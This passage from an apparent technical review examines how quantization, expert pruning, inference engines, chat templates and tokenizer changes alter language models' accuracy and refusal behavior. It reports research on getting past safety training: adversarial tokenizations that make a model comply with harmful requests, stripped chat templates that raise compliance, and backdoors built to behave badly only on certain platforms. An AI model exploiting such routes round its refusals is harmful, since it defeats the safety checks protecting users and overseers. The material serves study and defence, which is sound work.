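The changes in Ling-lite and GPT-OSS were not significant. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 2 points in the three models that became less safe, so an ordinary check would probably have passed them. Based on human labels, the increase was 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and a non-significant 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On requests without a jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change.

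Part of the difference between models comes from how they combine their experts. Suppose the router gives four experts weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.65. Dropping the last expert lowers the total to 0.60, which weakens the layer's output. Some models rescale the remaining weights to a fixed total, but the three that became less safe don't. Lowering the total without removing any experts increased harmful replies in all three.

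The rule for choosing experts affected the rate of harmful replies even within a single model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried three rules on Qwen1.5-MoE, each keeping about three experts per token on average. Always keeping the top three raised the rate by 18.4 points. Keeping experts until their combined weight passed a threshold raised it by 30.1 points. Dropping only the experts whose weight was far below the top expert's lowered it by 1.9 points, which was not significant.

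Most of the damage occurred at the start of the reply, as shallow alignment would predict. Of the 101 replies from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 differed from the original model's at the first token. Using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then fewer for the rest, reduced the change from +18.4 to −0.6 points. Moving the internal state back along the refusal direction removed 97 percent of the increase that arose at the first token, a much closer connection to that direction than Kaya found in rounded copies.

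There is less evidence on how permanently removing experts affects safety. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* tested two mixture-of-experts models and found that the effects of removing or merging experts depended heavily on the proportion of safety data. Merging was the least stable method, and quantization was generally more stable than either.

### Pruning compared with rounding

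At the same KL divergence, pruning and rounding cause about the same number of flips. The one clear exception in Felicio's comparison was removing layers, which caused about 6 percent fewer flips. Pruning and rounding matched less closely on computer code, because removing half of the weights spread the divergence over more tokens and so caused more flips than expected from its KL divergence.

Pruned models with nearly the same flip rate can perform very differently. In the earlier example of two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, the copy pruned by magnitude became much worse at math, while the one pruned with Wanda improved slightly.

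Accuracy is also a poor guide to refusal. A 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with three experts per token, but its rate of harmful replies fell by 8.5 points, while the three-expert version's rose by 18.4. For social bias, knowing the compression method isn't enough to predict the result. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* compared pruning, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) in Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and found that the effects differed strikingly from model to model.

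## How the software that runs a model changes its answers

Rounding and pruning change a model's weights, but even the same weights can give different answers when run in another inference engine or on another chip. Mistakes and unexpected settings cause some of these differences. Others appear even when both programs are correct, because computers round the results of addition.

### Why the order of addition matters

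Between 256 and 512, the BF16 format can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 1 to 256 in this format, it has to round 257, and the standard rule takes it back to 256. Adding another 1 has the same result. But if the chip adds the two 1s together first, it gets 258:

$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$

Both calculations follow the rules of the format at every step.

Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes the errors far smaller but doesn't eliminate them. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) had two Nvidia chips add up 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005, which should come to exactly 1. An A100 got 0.99999994 and an H100 got 0.99999905. Some chips also save time by shortening intermediate totals to 16 bits, according to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library.

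A language model does billions of these additions for each token, and the errors carry over from one layer to the next. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, which it did not, and ran the same weights on three systems:

| Engine | Attention kernels | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
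| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.2% | 43.8% |

The margins in favor of "No" are 0.5, 0 and −0.25 nats. Such round numbers suggest that the software rounded the logits to a coarse 16-bit grid, on which exact ties are common. This example is extreme; in most of Pape and colleagues' comparisons, the top token's log-probability typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01.

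These differences are small but consistent. With greedy decoding, Wimbauer and colleagues needed only 113 well-chosen prompts to identify which of 30 combinations of engine, attention kernels and GPU produced a model's replies. Each system therefore computes a slightly different version of the model, and averaging repeated runs on one system won't remove the difference.

### Where implementations differ

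Attention kernels are one source of differences in output. To process a token, they add up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and different kernels split this sum into different blocks. Prefix caching also changes the order of the additions, because an engine that reuses stored results for the start of a prompt processes the prompt in separate pieces.

Pape and colleagues found that CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine replays to save time, can also affect answers. Ollama and llama.cpp keep 32-bit totals during matrix multiplication, so their results round differently from those of a purely 16-bit calculation.

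Engines also differ in how they choose between tokens tied for the highest score. PyTorch always takes the one with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches for the top token in parallel, so its choice can depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

More precise arithmetic can make a new implementation of a model match the original less closely. In a mixture-of-experts model, the standard Hugging Face code rounds each expert's contribution to BF16 before adding it to the total. *MoE Numeric Parity*, an engineer's note by jianyuh (2026), describes another implementation that keeps the whole sum in 32 bits and rounds once at the end. The second method is more accurate, but its results don't match those of the Hugging Face code.

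### The same weights in six programs

To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Pape and colleagues ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. All six programs used the same 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and the same model of GPU, and handled one request at a time. They applied each chat template themselves so that the programs wouldn't format the prompts differently, and averaged every score over 12 runs.

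They used four benchmarks, including GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The gaps in this table are between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the six programs:

| Model | GSM8K, reference | GSM8K, Ollama | Gap on GSM8K (points) | Gap on GPQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 10.2 | 3.5 |
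| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The choice of program made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models' scores on GSM8K, and both large gaps came from Ollama. On GPQA, every model's score differed between programs, but each question is worth half a point, so a 4-point gap is only about eight questions.

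The R1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, changed the most. Its final answers in Ollama differed from the reference's on 27 percent of GSM8K problems, and its GPQA replies were more than 9,000 tokens shorter on average. Its GSM8K gap was 17.2 points on a different type of GPU and stayed nearly the same with sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

No engine was consistently better than the others. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models kept the same ranking as in the reference, so the choice of engine matters most when two models have similar scores.

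### Hidden settings and numerical drift

Pape and colleagues then looked for the causes by undoing one feature of an engine at a time. These are the resulting changes in GSM8K accuracy, in points:

| Change to the engine | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Distill 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden start token | Ollama | +8.3 | +7.4 | not applicable |
| Remove hidden start token | LMDeploy | not applicable | +4.7 | not applicable |
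| Turn off repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.7 | +11.7 | 0.0 |
| Turn off prefix caching | Ollama | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Turn off prefix caching | llama.cpp | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Turn off prefix caching | vLLM | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | vLLM | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The two settings with the largest effects are the extra start token and Ollama's repetition penalty. Many chat templates already supply a start token, so adding another probably makes the prompt begin with two. Qwen3's template doesn't use this token, and Qwen3 4B was unaffected.

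Ollama sets the repetition penalty to 1.1 by default. In its usual form, the penalty divides a repeated token's positive logit by 1.1. A repeated token with a logit of 22 drops to 20 and ranks below an unused token with a logit of 21. This is a serious handicap in math problems, where the solution has to repeat the same numbers.

These two settings are enough to explain Ollama's low scores. For Llama, the gains from fixing each one add up to 10.0 points, close to the 9.9 points by which Ollama trailed the reference. For R1, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the two effects probably overlap. In LMDeploy, removing the extra token brought R1 to within 0.3 points of the reference. An operator can fix all of these problems without changing the weights.

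The other changes affect only the arithmetic or the handling of ties, and they shifted GSM8K accuracy by about one percentage point at most, in either direction. The largest shift on GPQA was 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. No optimization consistently raised or lowered scores, and some individual answers changed even when accuracy stayed the same. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' internal states layer by layer and found that small differences built up across the layers, with no one layer responsible.

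The R1 model may be unusually sensitive. Liu's *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also takes its main figures from this model. Changing only the batch size and the number or version of GPUs changed the model's accuracy by up to 9 percent and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. Results from one small model don't show how sensitive reasoning models are in general.

The main safety result also comes from R1. Pape and colleagues sent jailbreak prompts to two of the models in all six programs. R1's rate of harmful compliance was 51.8 percent in vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points across the programs. Llama 3.1 8B rarely complied in any program, and its rate in vLLM was 2 percent. The tests of individual causes covered only math and science questions, so it isn't clear whether R1's variation came from hidden settings, which affected this model in two of the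 programs, or from numerical drift.

The Llama result is somewhat reassuring about Kadadekar's audit of quantized models, which ran the baselines in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies outside it. Ollama's settings lowered Llama 3.1 8B's math score by 10 points without making the model noticeably easier to jailbreak. But the model complied so rarely that this test couldn't have shown whether the settings made it refuse more.

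Numerical drift can become much more dangerous when an attacker deliberately prepares the weights to exploit it. Pape and colleagues cite recent studies in which attackers built backdoors that depend on these differences, so that a model behaves normally on one platform and badly on another. A safety test run only on the first platform would miss the backdoor.

### Changing only the attention kernels

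Switching engines changes many things at once, but Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only vLLM's attention kernels, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer. On 256 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, the switch changed the text of 55 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies, 43 percent of Mistral-7B's and 39 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. Rerunning Qwen3-8B without switching kernels changed fewer than 1 percent of its replies.

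A very low rate of token flips is enough to produce this much change. Under the earlier formula, which assumes that flips are independent, a rate of 0.3 percent would alter about 55 percent of 265-token replies.

Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 percent of the problems when run with FlashAttention and 92.6 percent when run with FlashInfer, a net difference of six problems. Verma didn't repeat the comparison on other problems, so this is weak evidence that one set of kernels gives better answers than the other.

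Verma did a more thorough test of prefix caching, using five separate sets of 200 problems:

| Model | Replies with different text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 |

Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's replies changed, but only about 3 percent switched between right and wrong, with almost as many switching in one direction as in the other. None of the net changes was large compared with the variation between sets of problems. The random weight errors in Kaya's experiments also changed individual replies without a consistent shift on average. The share of changed decisions could be higher outside math, for example on borderline requests.

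Operators are unlikely to give up these optimizations just to keep outputs identical. When 40 queries shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, prefix caching made each one five to eight times faster. In another of Verma's tests, running without CUDA graphs cut tokens generated per second by 38 percent.

### Whether integer arithmetic removes the differences

Whole numbers don't have this problem with addition. As long as the total fits in the available bits, a computer gets exactly the same result in any order. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, tested whether this makes two kernels interchangeable when a model stores both its weights and its intermediate results as 8-bit integers. Such a layer computes

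$Y = (A W^\top)\, s_a\, s_w$

where $A$ holds the rounded inputs, $W$ holds the rounded weights, and $s_a$ and $s_w$ are their scales. No product in the tested models could exceed 16,256 in size, so a 32-bit total could hold at least 132,104 of them. The largest layer added up only 12,288.

Chen switched vLLM's integer kernel from CUTLASS to Triton and changed nothing else. Qwen3-1.7B continued 64 pieces of text with each kernel, using greedy decoding, and all 64 continuations differed between the kernels. In a smaller test, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart.

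The kernels gave different results because they multiply the exact total by two scales that aren't whole numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits after each step and multiplies a total of 123 by scales of 0.457 and 0.789. If it multiplies the total by the first scale and then the second, it gets 56.2 and then 44.3. If it multiplies the two scales together first, it gets 0.361 and then 44.4.

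To check this explanation, Chen replaced the scales with powers of two. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two normally requires no rounding, just as multiplying a decimal number by 10 only moves the decimal point. Given identical inputs, the kernels' outputs then matched exactly in all 448 layers of two models. With the real scales, they had matched in 18 layers, although only about 5 in every million numbers differed, and none by more than one BF16 step.

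Using powers of two for the weight scales throughout the model also made the full continuations identical in 8 of 8 cases for the 1.7B model and 16 of 16 for an 8B model. Removing the suspected cause removed the disagreement, which is strong evidence that it was the cause. But only one of eight continuations matched between vLLM and SGLang, since attention and several other parts of the model still use floating-point arithmetic. Chen also didn't measure whether the new scales made the model worse.

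Integer arithmetic kept the disagreement small within each layer. In a separate test of two kernels that use 8-bit floating-point numbers, the share of results that differed rose from 8 to 53 percent as the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms. For the integer kernels, that share stayed at a few per million.

Switching integer kernels changed the model's top choice of token at 4.7 percent of positions when both versions read the same text. The rate was 34 percent among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins between the top two choices, and it reached zero only at margins above about 9. Tiny differences in each layer can therefore grow large enough to reverse some choices that weren't near-ties, at least in this small model.

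Chen found an even higher flip rate, 8.6 percent, without switching kernels. Chen compared the model's choices when it processed a finished text in one pass with its choices when it generated the text one token at a time. Studies that measure flips by feeding a model finished text may therefore not show exactly what it would do in use.

### Faults in production

Numerical drift also makes real faults harder to find. Two correct engines give slightly different results, so a difference doesn't prove that either one is broken. Fast engines also split up a model and store its numbers differently from the reference code, so comparing the two directly usually takes a lot of manual work. University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026), a tool for tracing such faults, addresses this second problem.

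*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three faults in the company's own systems. One was a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ. Another was a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, which sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. This misconfiguration affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

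The remaining fault was in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens before the model samples one. Anthropic's software used an approximate method for speed, and a change to the code exposed a hidden bug in the program that translates the code for the chip. The method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Failures could also depend on which operations ran before or after it or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

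This bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, also lists Opus 3 among the models with degraded output. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some calculations to 32 bits, even though this was slightly slower. The company's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, had not caught the problems in time.

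In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (spring 2026), Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the model and said that the inference layer was unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another added an instruction for the model to keep its text short, which reduced scores by 3 percent on one evaluation.

The third change was a bug in a feature meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. The software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it did so on every later turn as well. Claude kept working, but "without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing," and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug during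 internal testing.

This fault is more relevant to the question of goals than a changed math answer is, because it disrupted the agent's work over many steps, but it doesn't show that the model's goals changed. An agent needs a record of its plans to carry them out, and the surrounding software can lose that record while the weights stay the same.

### Training for the engine that will run the model

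Developers usually train a model with one program and serve it with another, and differences between the two can spoil a small correction. Sandha and colleagues therefore matched their training program's arithmetic to vLLM's, in addition to training on the rounded weights.

They compared the two programs operation by operation on the original model and imitated each difference they found. They found two differences for the BF16 release. The engine rounded attention data to 8 bits when it used the KV cache, and the training program set a minimum for one quantity that the engine left unrestricted.

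The match mattered because their correction improved the model's predictions of the desired actions by only a few ten-thousandths of a nat per token, and one mismatched operation could change those predictions by more than that. In trials on a smaller model, leaving out the 8-bit rounding during training lost more than half of the improvement once the model was deployed. With the lower limit still in place, most of the training went into compensating for the mismatch instead of learning the new behavior.

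In the main comparison, an ordinary adapter lost most of its benchmark gain. Its training included neither precaution, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from the mismatch with the engine.

Keeping the adapter separate from the main weights didn't solve the problem. In a smaller model, rounding in the engine reduced the adapter to 40 to 50 percent of its intended strength. With an earlier adapter for the large model, the engine skipped 80 of the 232 parts the adapter was supposed to modify and gave no error message.

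In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. One program often generates the attempts while another calculates how to adjust the weights. If the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens, the training program is adjusting a slightly different model from the one that made the attempts.

Matching works only for a particular setup. If the engine changes, Sandha and colleagues advise repeating the comparison and retraining the adapter if any operation no longer matches. Their correction changed the adapted weights by only about 0.003 percent overall. A copy of the model could lose a correction this small when it moves to a new engine, even if every weight stays the same. The effects of more extensive training should depend less on one engine's arithmetic.

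## How tokenizer changes alter behavior

One hidden start token lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a math benchmark by about 8 points when the model ran in Ollama. A tokenizer change can alter most of the tokens a model reads, not just one.

The effect of a tokenizer change depends on what changes. New rules for splitting text divide the same text into different tokens from the same vocabulary, and a new chat template changes the special tokens around the text. Neither changes the weights, but a new vocabulary does, and it usually requires further training.

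### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte-pair encoding, an older compression method, to build vocabularies for translation software. Many language models now use a version of it. The method starts with single characters as tokens. It counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

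In their toy example, the training text has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". If "·" marks the end of a word, the first four new tokens are "r·", "lo", "low" and "er·". To cut a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and makes the same joins in the same order. The word "lower" isn't in the training text, but the tokenizer can still build it from known pieces:

| Step | Tokens |
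|---|---|
| Split into characters | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| Join "r" and "·" | l, o, w, e, r· |
| Join "l" and "o" | lo, w, e, r· |
| Join "lo" and "w" | low, e, r· |
| Join "e" and "r·" | low, er· |

The vocabulary still contains all the smaller pieces, so "lo", "w" and "er·" also spell "lower". "Low" can be written in three ways and "er·" in three, so "lower" has nine tokenizations. The tokenizer always produces "low" and "er·", so this is the canonical tokenization. A sentence of ten such words would have about 3.5 billion tokenizations, and only one would be canonical.

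Each token's number picks out one row in a table of learned embedding vectors. If "low" is token 31, the model looks up row 31, and the rest of the weights adjusted to that row's contents during training. Swapping numbers 31 and 58 in the vocabulary file would give the model the wrong vector every time "low" appeared, even though the weights were unchanged. The same numbers label the logits, so the swap would also garble the model's output. Reproducing a model's behavior therefore requires its original tokenizer as well as its weights.

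Models can still process many tokenizations that were absent from their training data, because ordinary training text contains fragments of words. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan et al., 2025) found that early layers combine the pieces of a word at its last token. Later layers produce a vector close to the one the word would have had as a single token.

### Faults that change the cuts

Before a tokenizer joins characters into tokens, it usually splits the text into chunks such as words, punctuation marks and groups of digits, and it never joins characters from different chunks. The model's developer sets the rules for this splitting, called pre-tokenization, before training. If a program that runs the model uses different rules, it can turn the same text into different tokens even when the vocabulary and weights are correct.

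This happened to many 4-bit and other compressed copies of Llama 3 in 2024. In the Hugging Face discussion *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, the user smcleod pointed out that many of the files lacked the setting that identifies the right rules. When llama.cpp loaded such a file, it used a default instead and warned that "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" The llama.cpp developer ggerganov (2024) had just added the setting to the GGUF format, along with support for Llama 3's rules and new tests of how the software splits numbers.

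A later fix, *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*, corrected how llama.cpp splits HTML tags and runs of spaces into tokens for Google's Gemma models. Model files converted before the fix kept the fault until users converted the models again. The developers also noticed that Hugging Face's tokenizer for Gemma handles long runs of spaces oddly and doesn't match SentencePiece, another tokenizer, so the reference software doesn't provide a single canonical tokenization in such cases.

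The warning about Llama 3 concerned text quality, so it doesn't show whether the faulty files also changed the model's refusals. Experiments that deliberately change where text is split into tokens give some idea of what to expect.

### Small effects on average, large effects in places

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) tested chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the text tokenized in ways the models had not seen in training. The models kept up to 93.4 percent of their original performance with random tokenizations, and up to 90.8 percent when every character was a separate token. Stronger models generally kept more of their performance.

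Some tokenization changes improved performance. Splitting text into characters raised scores on code and on tasks such as manipulating letters by up to 14 percent. Grouping the digits of large numbers from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, improved arithmetic by 33 percent. An operator could therefore have a good reason to change the tokenization rules.

English results may not carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) made similar comparisons in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* and found that models are less robust in some languages than in others.

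Benchmark averages can also conceal large local effects. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, looked for these by making the smallest possible change, which is to split one token in two. They took 20 sentences and tried every split the vocabulary allowed, 526 in total. Each time they measured how much less likely a fixed continuation became:

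$\Delta = \log p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{canonical}) - \log p(\text{continuation} \mid \text{split})$

The median split lowered the continuation's log-probability by 0.11 nats, which reduces its probability by about 10 percent. In 39 percent of cases, the split made the continuation more likely. But in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" lowered the log-probability by 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by about 56. Among the splits that made the continuation less likely, the tenth with the largest drops in log-probability accounted for a third of the total drop.

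It's hard to predict which splits will matter. Wolf and colleagues tried using seven features, including the token's frequency, its length and where it was split. The sentence a split came from explained 18 percent of the variation on its own, and adding the seven features raised this to 21 percent. Code was more sensitive than prose, with a median effect of +0.29 nats compared with +0.13 for Wikipedia text.

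These measurements come from OLMo-2-7B before its chat training. Repeating them on the chat versions of three model families showed that chat training changed which positions were sensitive. In Olmo-3, only about a tenth of the original pattern remained. The sensitive positions in one version of a model are therefore a poor guide to those in the next.

### When identical text no longer triggers refusal

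Geh and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) that an attacker can search for tokenizations of a harmful request that make a safety-trained model comply. The characters in the request don't change.

Wolf and colleagues measured the effect by giving 200 harmful requests to the chat version of OLMo-2-7B and using an automated judge to assess its replies. The model gave no unsafe replies when the requests had their canonical tokenizations, but it gave unsafe replies to 40.0 percent of them when the tokenizations were found by search. With heavily fragmented tokenizations chosen at random, it gave unsafe replies on 22.8 percent of attempts.

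The true rates are probably lower. A person checked 56 replies that the judge had called unsafe in an earlier run, and only 39 provided harmful help. Most of the others were off topic or were refusals.

People who can only type text into a chat window can't choose how the tokenizer cuts it. The attack works on models that people run themselves and on services that accept token IDs directly. The random result is more relevant to accidental faults, but a fault like the one in the Llama 3 files changes only some of the cuts, so its effect on refusal would probably be smaller than 22.8 percent.

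To see what had changed inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal state at the end of each request. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or weapons. They trained both on canonical tokenizations and then applied them to 63 harmful requests in three forms:

| Tokenization | Harmful requests classified as harmful | Topics identified correctly |
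|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, equally fragmented | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Searched | 31.7% | 58.7% |

The topic remained partly readable in every form, since accuracy stayed above the 35 percent that always guessing the most common topic would have achieved. The searched tokenizations did no more damage to the topic signal than random ones of the same depth, but they did much more damage to the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The model still partly represented what the request was about, but it no longer represented the request as one to refuse.

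A further experiment showed that the rest of the refusal process still worked. Wolf and colleagues took 80 tokenizations, found by search, that had produced unsafe replies and pushed the model's internal state along the refusal direction. The model then refused 79 percent of them, and unsafe replies fell to 5 percent. With a push of the same size in a random direction, 92.5 percent of replies were still unsafe.

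The push was imprecise, and in an earlier version of the test it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless requests. But it restored refusal far more reliably than movement along the refusal direction had predicted refusal in rounded copies. One likely reason is that a new tokenization doesn't change the weights, so whatever turns the signal into a refusal is undamaged.

Zheng and colleagues suggested that a model may process odd tokenizations much as it does misspellings. Consistent with this, random spelling changes to the same harmful requests raised OLMo's rate of unsafe replies from zero to 19.5 percent, even with the canonical tokenizer. So refusal can depend on the surface form of a request as well as its meaning.

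### Training a model to ignore the cuts

Wolf and colleagues also trained models to behave the same way however the tokenizer cuts a prompt. The original model reads the canonical tokenization and writes a reply $y$. A copy reads another tokenization $t_i$ of the same prompt, and training makes its predictions match the original's at each position $j$ of that reply:

$D_i = \sum_j \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid t_{\text{canonical}}, y_{<j}) \,\|\, p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\big)$

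Here $y_{<j}$ is the part of the reply before position $j$. The method needs no labels for which requests to refuse, because the original's behavior is the target. In the main experiment, Wolf and colleagues used 5,600 prompts, about 28 percent of them harmful, and eight random tokenizations of each.

They left the replies in canonical form because varying them would force the model to predict the random cuts as well as the words. Varying the prompt doesn't change what a perfect model would predict, since the prompt's tokenization carries no information about the right answer. If "lower" appeared in its nine tokenizations equally often, even a perfect model would incur a loss of $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats, each time it wrote the word. Models trained on randomly cut replies also began writing that way, with up to 92 percent of their tokens departing from the canonical form.

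The training worked against searched tokenizations in all three models, but every model lost some ability. In this table, IFEval is a test of following instructions, and the safe requests are ones that merely sound alarming:

| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Change on MMLU (points) | Change on GSM8K | Change on IFEval | Safe requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
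| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0%, 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 | 6.5%, 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0%, 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | 6.2%, 16.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5%, 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 | 6.5%, 5.2% |

In the trained OLMo under attack, the original probe classified 92 percent of the harmful requests as harmful, up from 32 percent. The signal therefore still lay along the same directions as before.

The result depended on including harmful prompts in the training. With only harmless prompts, unsafe replies fell only to 31.5 percent and the probe hardly improved, at 33 percent. Yet this training removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's final internal states for random and canonical tokenizations of harmful requests. A copy can therefore become much more like its original on an overall measure of internal similarity and still fail to refuse harmful requests.

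The training also affected an unrelated attack, which adds text to the end of a request. Its success rate rose from 65.5 to 81.6 percent in OLMo and from 46.5 to 73.5 percent in Gemma, but fell in Llama. Another version of the training, which matched internal states instead of predictions, made both attacks less successful in all three models. But it lowered Llama's MMLU score by 29 points and Gemma's GSM8K score by 54 points. For someone who wants to preserve a model, the training removes one difference from the original but creates others.

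### Special tokens and chat templates

Most of a chat model's safety training uses text formatted with a chat template, whose special tokens mark who is speaking. An operator can drop some of these tokens by sending text without a template or with another model's template.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested what happens to three unmodified models when parts of the template are missing. The figures are the share of harmful requests in HarmBench with which each model complied:

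| Model | Full template | No start or end markers | No speaker markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Without any template, Llama complied with harmful requests almost three times as often. Qwen complied most often when only the speaker markers were missing, so a damaged template can be more harmful than none. On a second set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, removing the template raised compliance by 4 to 9 points in the three models. Automated judges labeled all the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the direction of the change was the same on both sets.

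These changes are larger than most of the net shifts Kaya measured after 4-bit rounding, even though no weights changed. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusal with the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If a model's goals were tied to those markers in the same way, a copy with the same weights but the wrong template could act on those goals less reliably, though these tests covered only harmful requests.

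Researchers make template mistakes too. In the first version of their study, Wolf and colleagues generated OLMo's replies without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and their attack software left out a line break. They reported that the attack succeeded on 56.5 percent of requests. After they corrected the template and reran everything, it succeeded on 40.0 percent. Other changes to the search may explain some of the difference, but the model's weights were the same both times.

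### Moving a model to a new vocabulary

Developers also revise tokenizers between versions of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that an updated tokenizer improved how the model processes text. The same input now takes between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, which produces about 30 percent more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's, according to documentation that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Text that once filled a million-token context window would now need about 1.3 million tokens, so an agent with the same limit can fit less of its earlier work in the window.

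In safety tests of the new Opus, Anthropic reported low rates of deception and cooperation with misuse, similar to those of Opus 4.6. The new model was more honest and better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, but somewhat more likely to give overly detailed advice on controlled substances. These results can't show the effect of the tokenizer change, because the two versions differ in many other ways. Anthropic also didn't specify in the announcement whether the vocabulary changed or only the rules for splitting text into tokens.

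Moving an existing model to a new vocabulary raises a more specific problem, which is how to fill in the rows for tokens it has never used. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a common method. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their old vectors, and a new token starts with the average of the vectors for its old pieces. If "lower·" became a single token, its starting vector would be

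$e_{\text{lower·}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{low}} + e_{\text{er·}}\right)$

The average is only a rough substitute because it ignores the order of the two pieces. The model also used to receive them at separate positions, where its early layers could combine them. The output side has a similar problem. If the old model gave "low" a probability of 0.2 and then "er·" a probability of 0.3, the whole word had a probability of 0.06, which the new model has to produce in one step.

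*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) borrows the missing information from a second model, called the donor, that already has the new tokens. The method approximates each new token's vector in the donor as a mixture of a few tokens that both models share, then mixes the first model's vectors in the same proportions:

$d_{\text{new}} \approx \sum_i a_i d_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_{\text{new}} = \sum_i a_i b_i$

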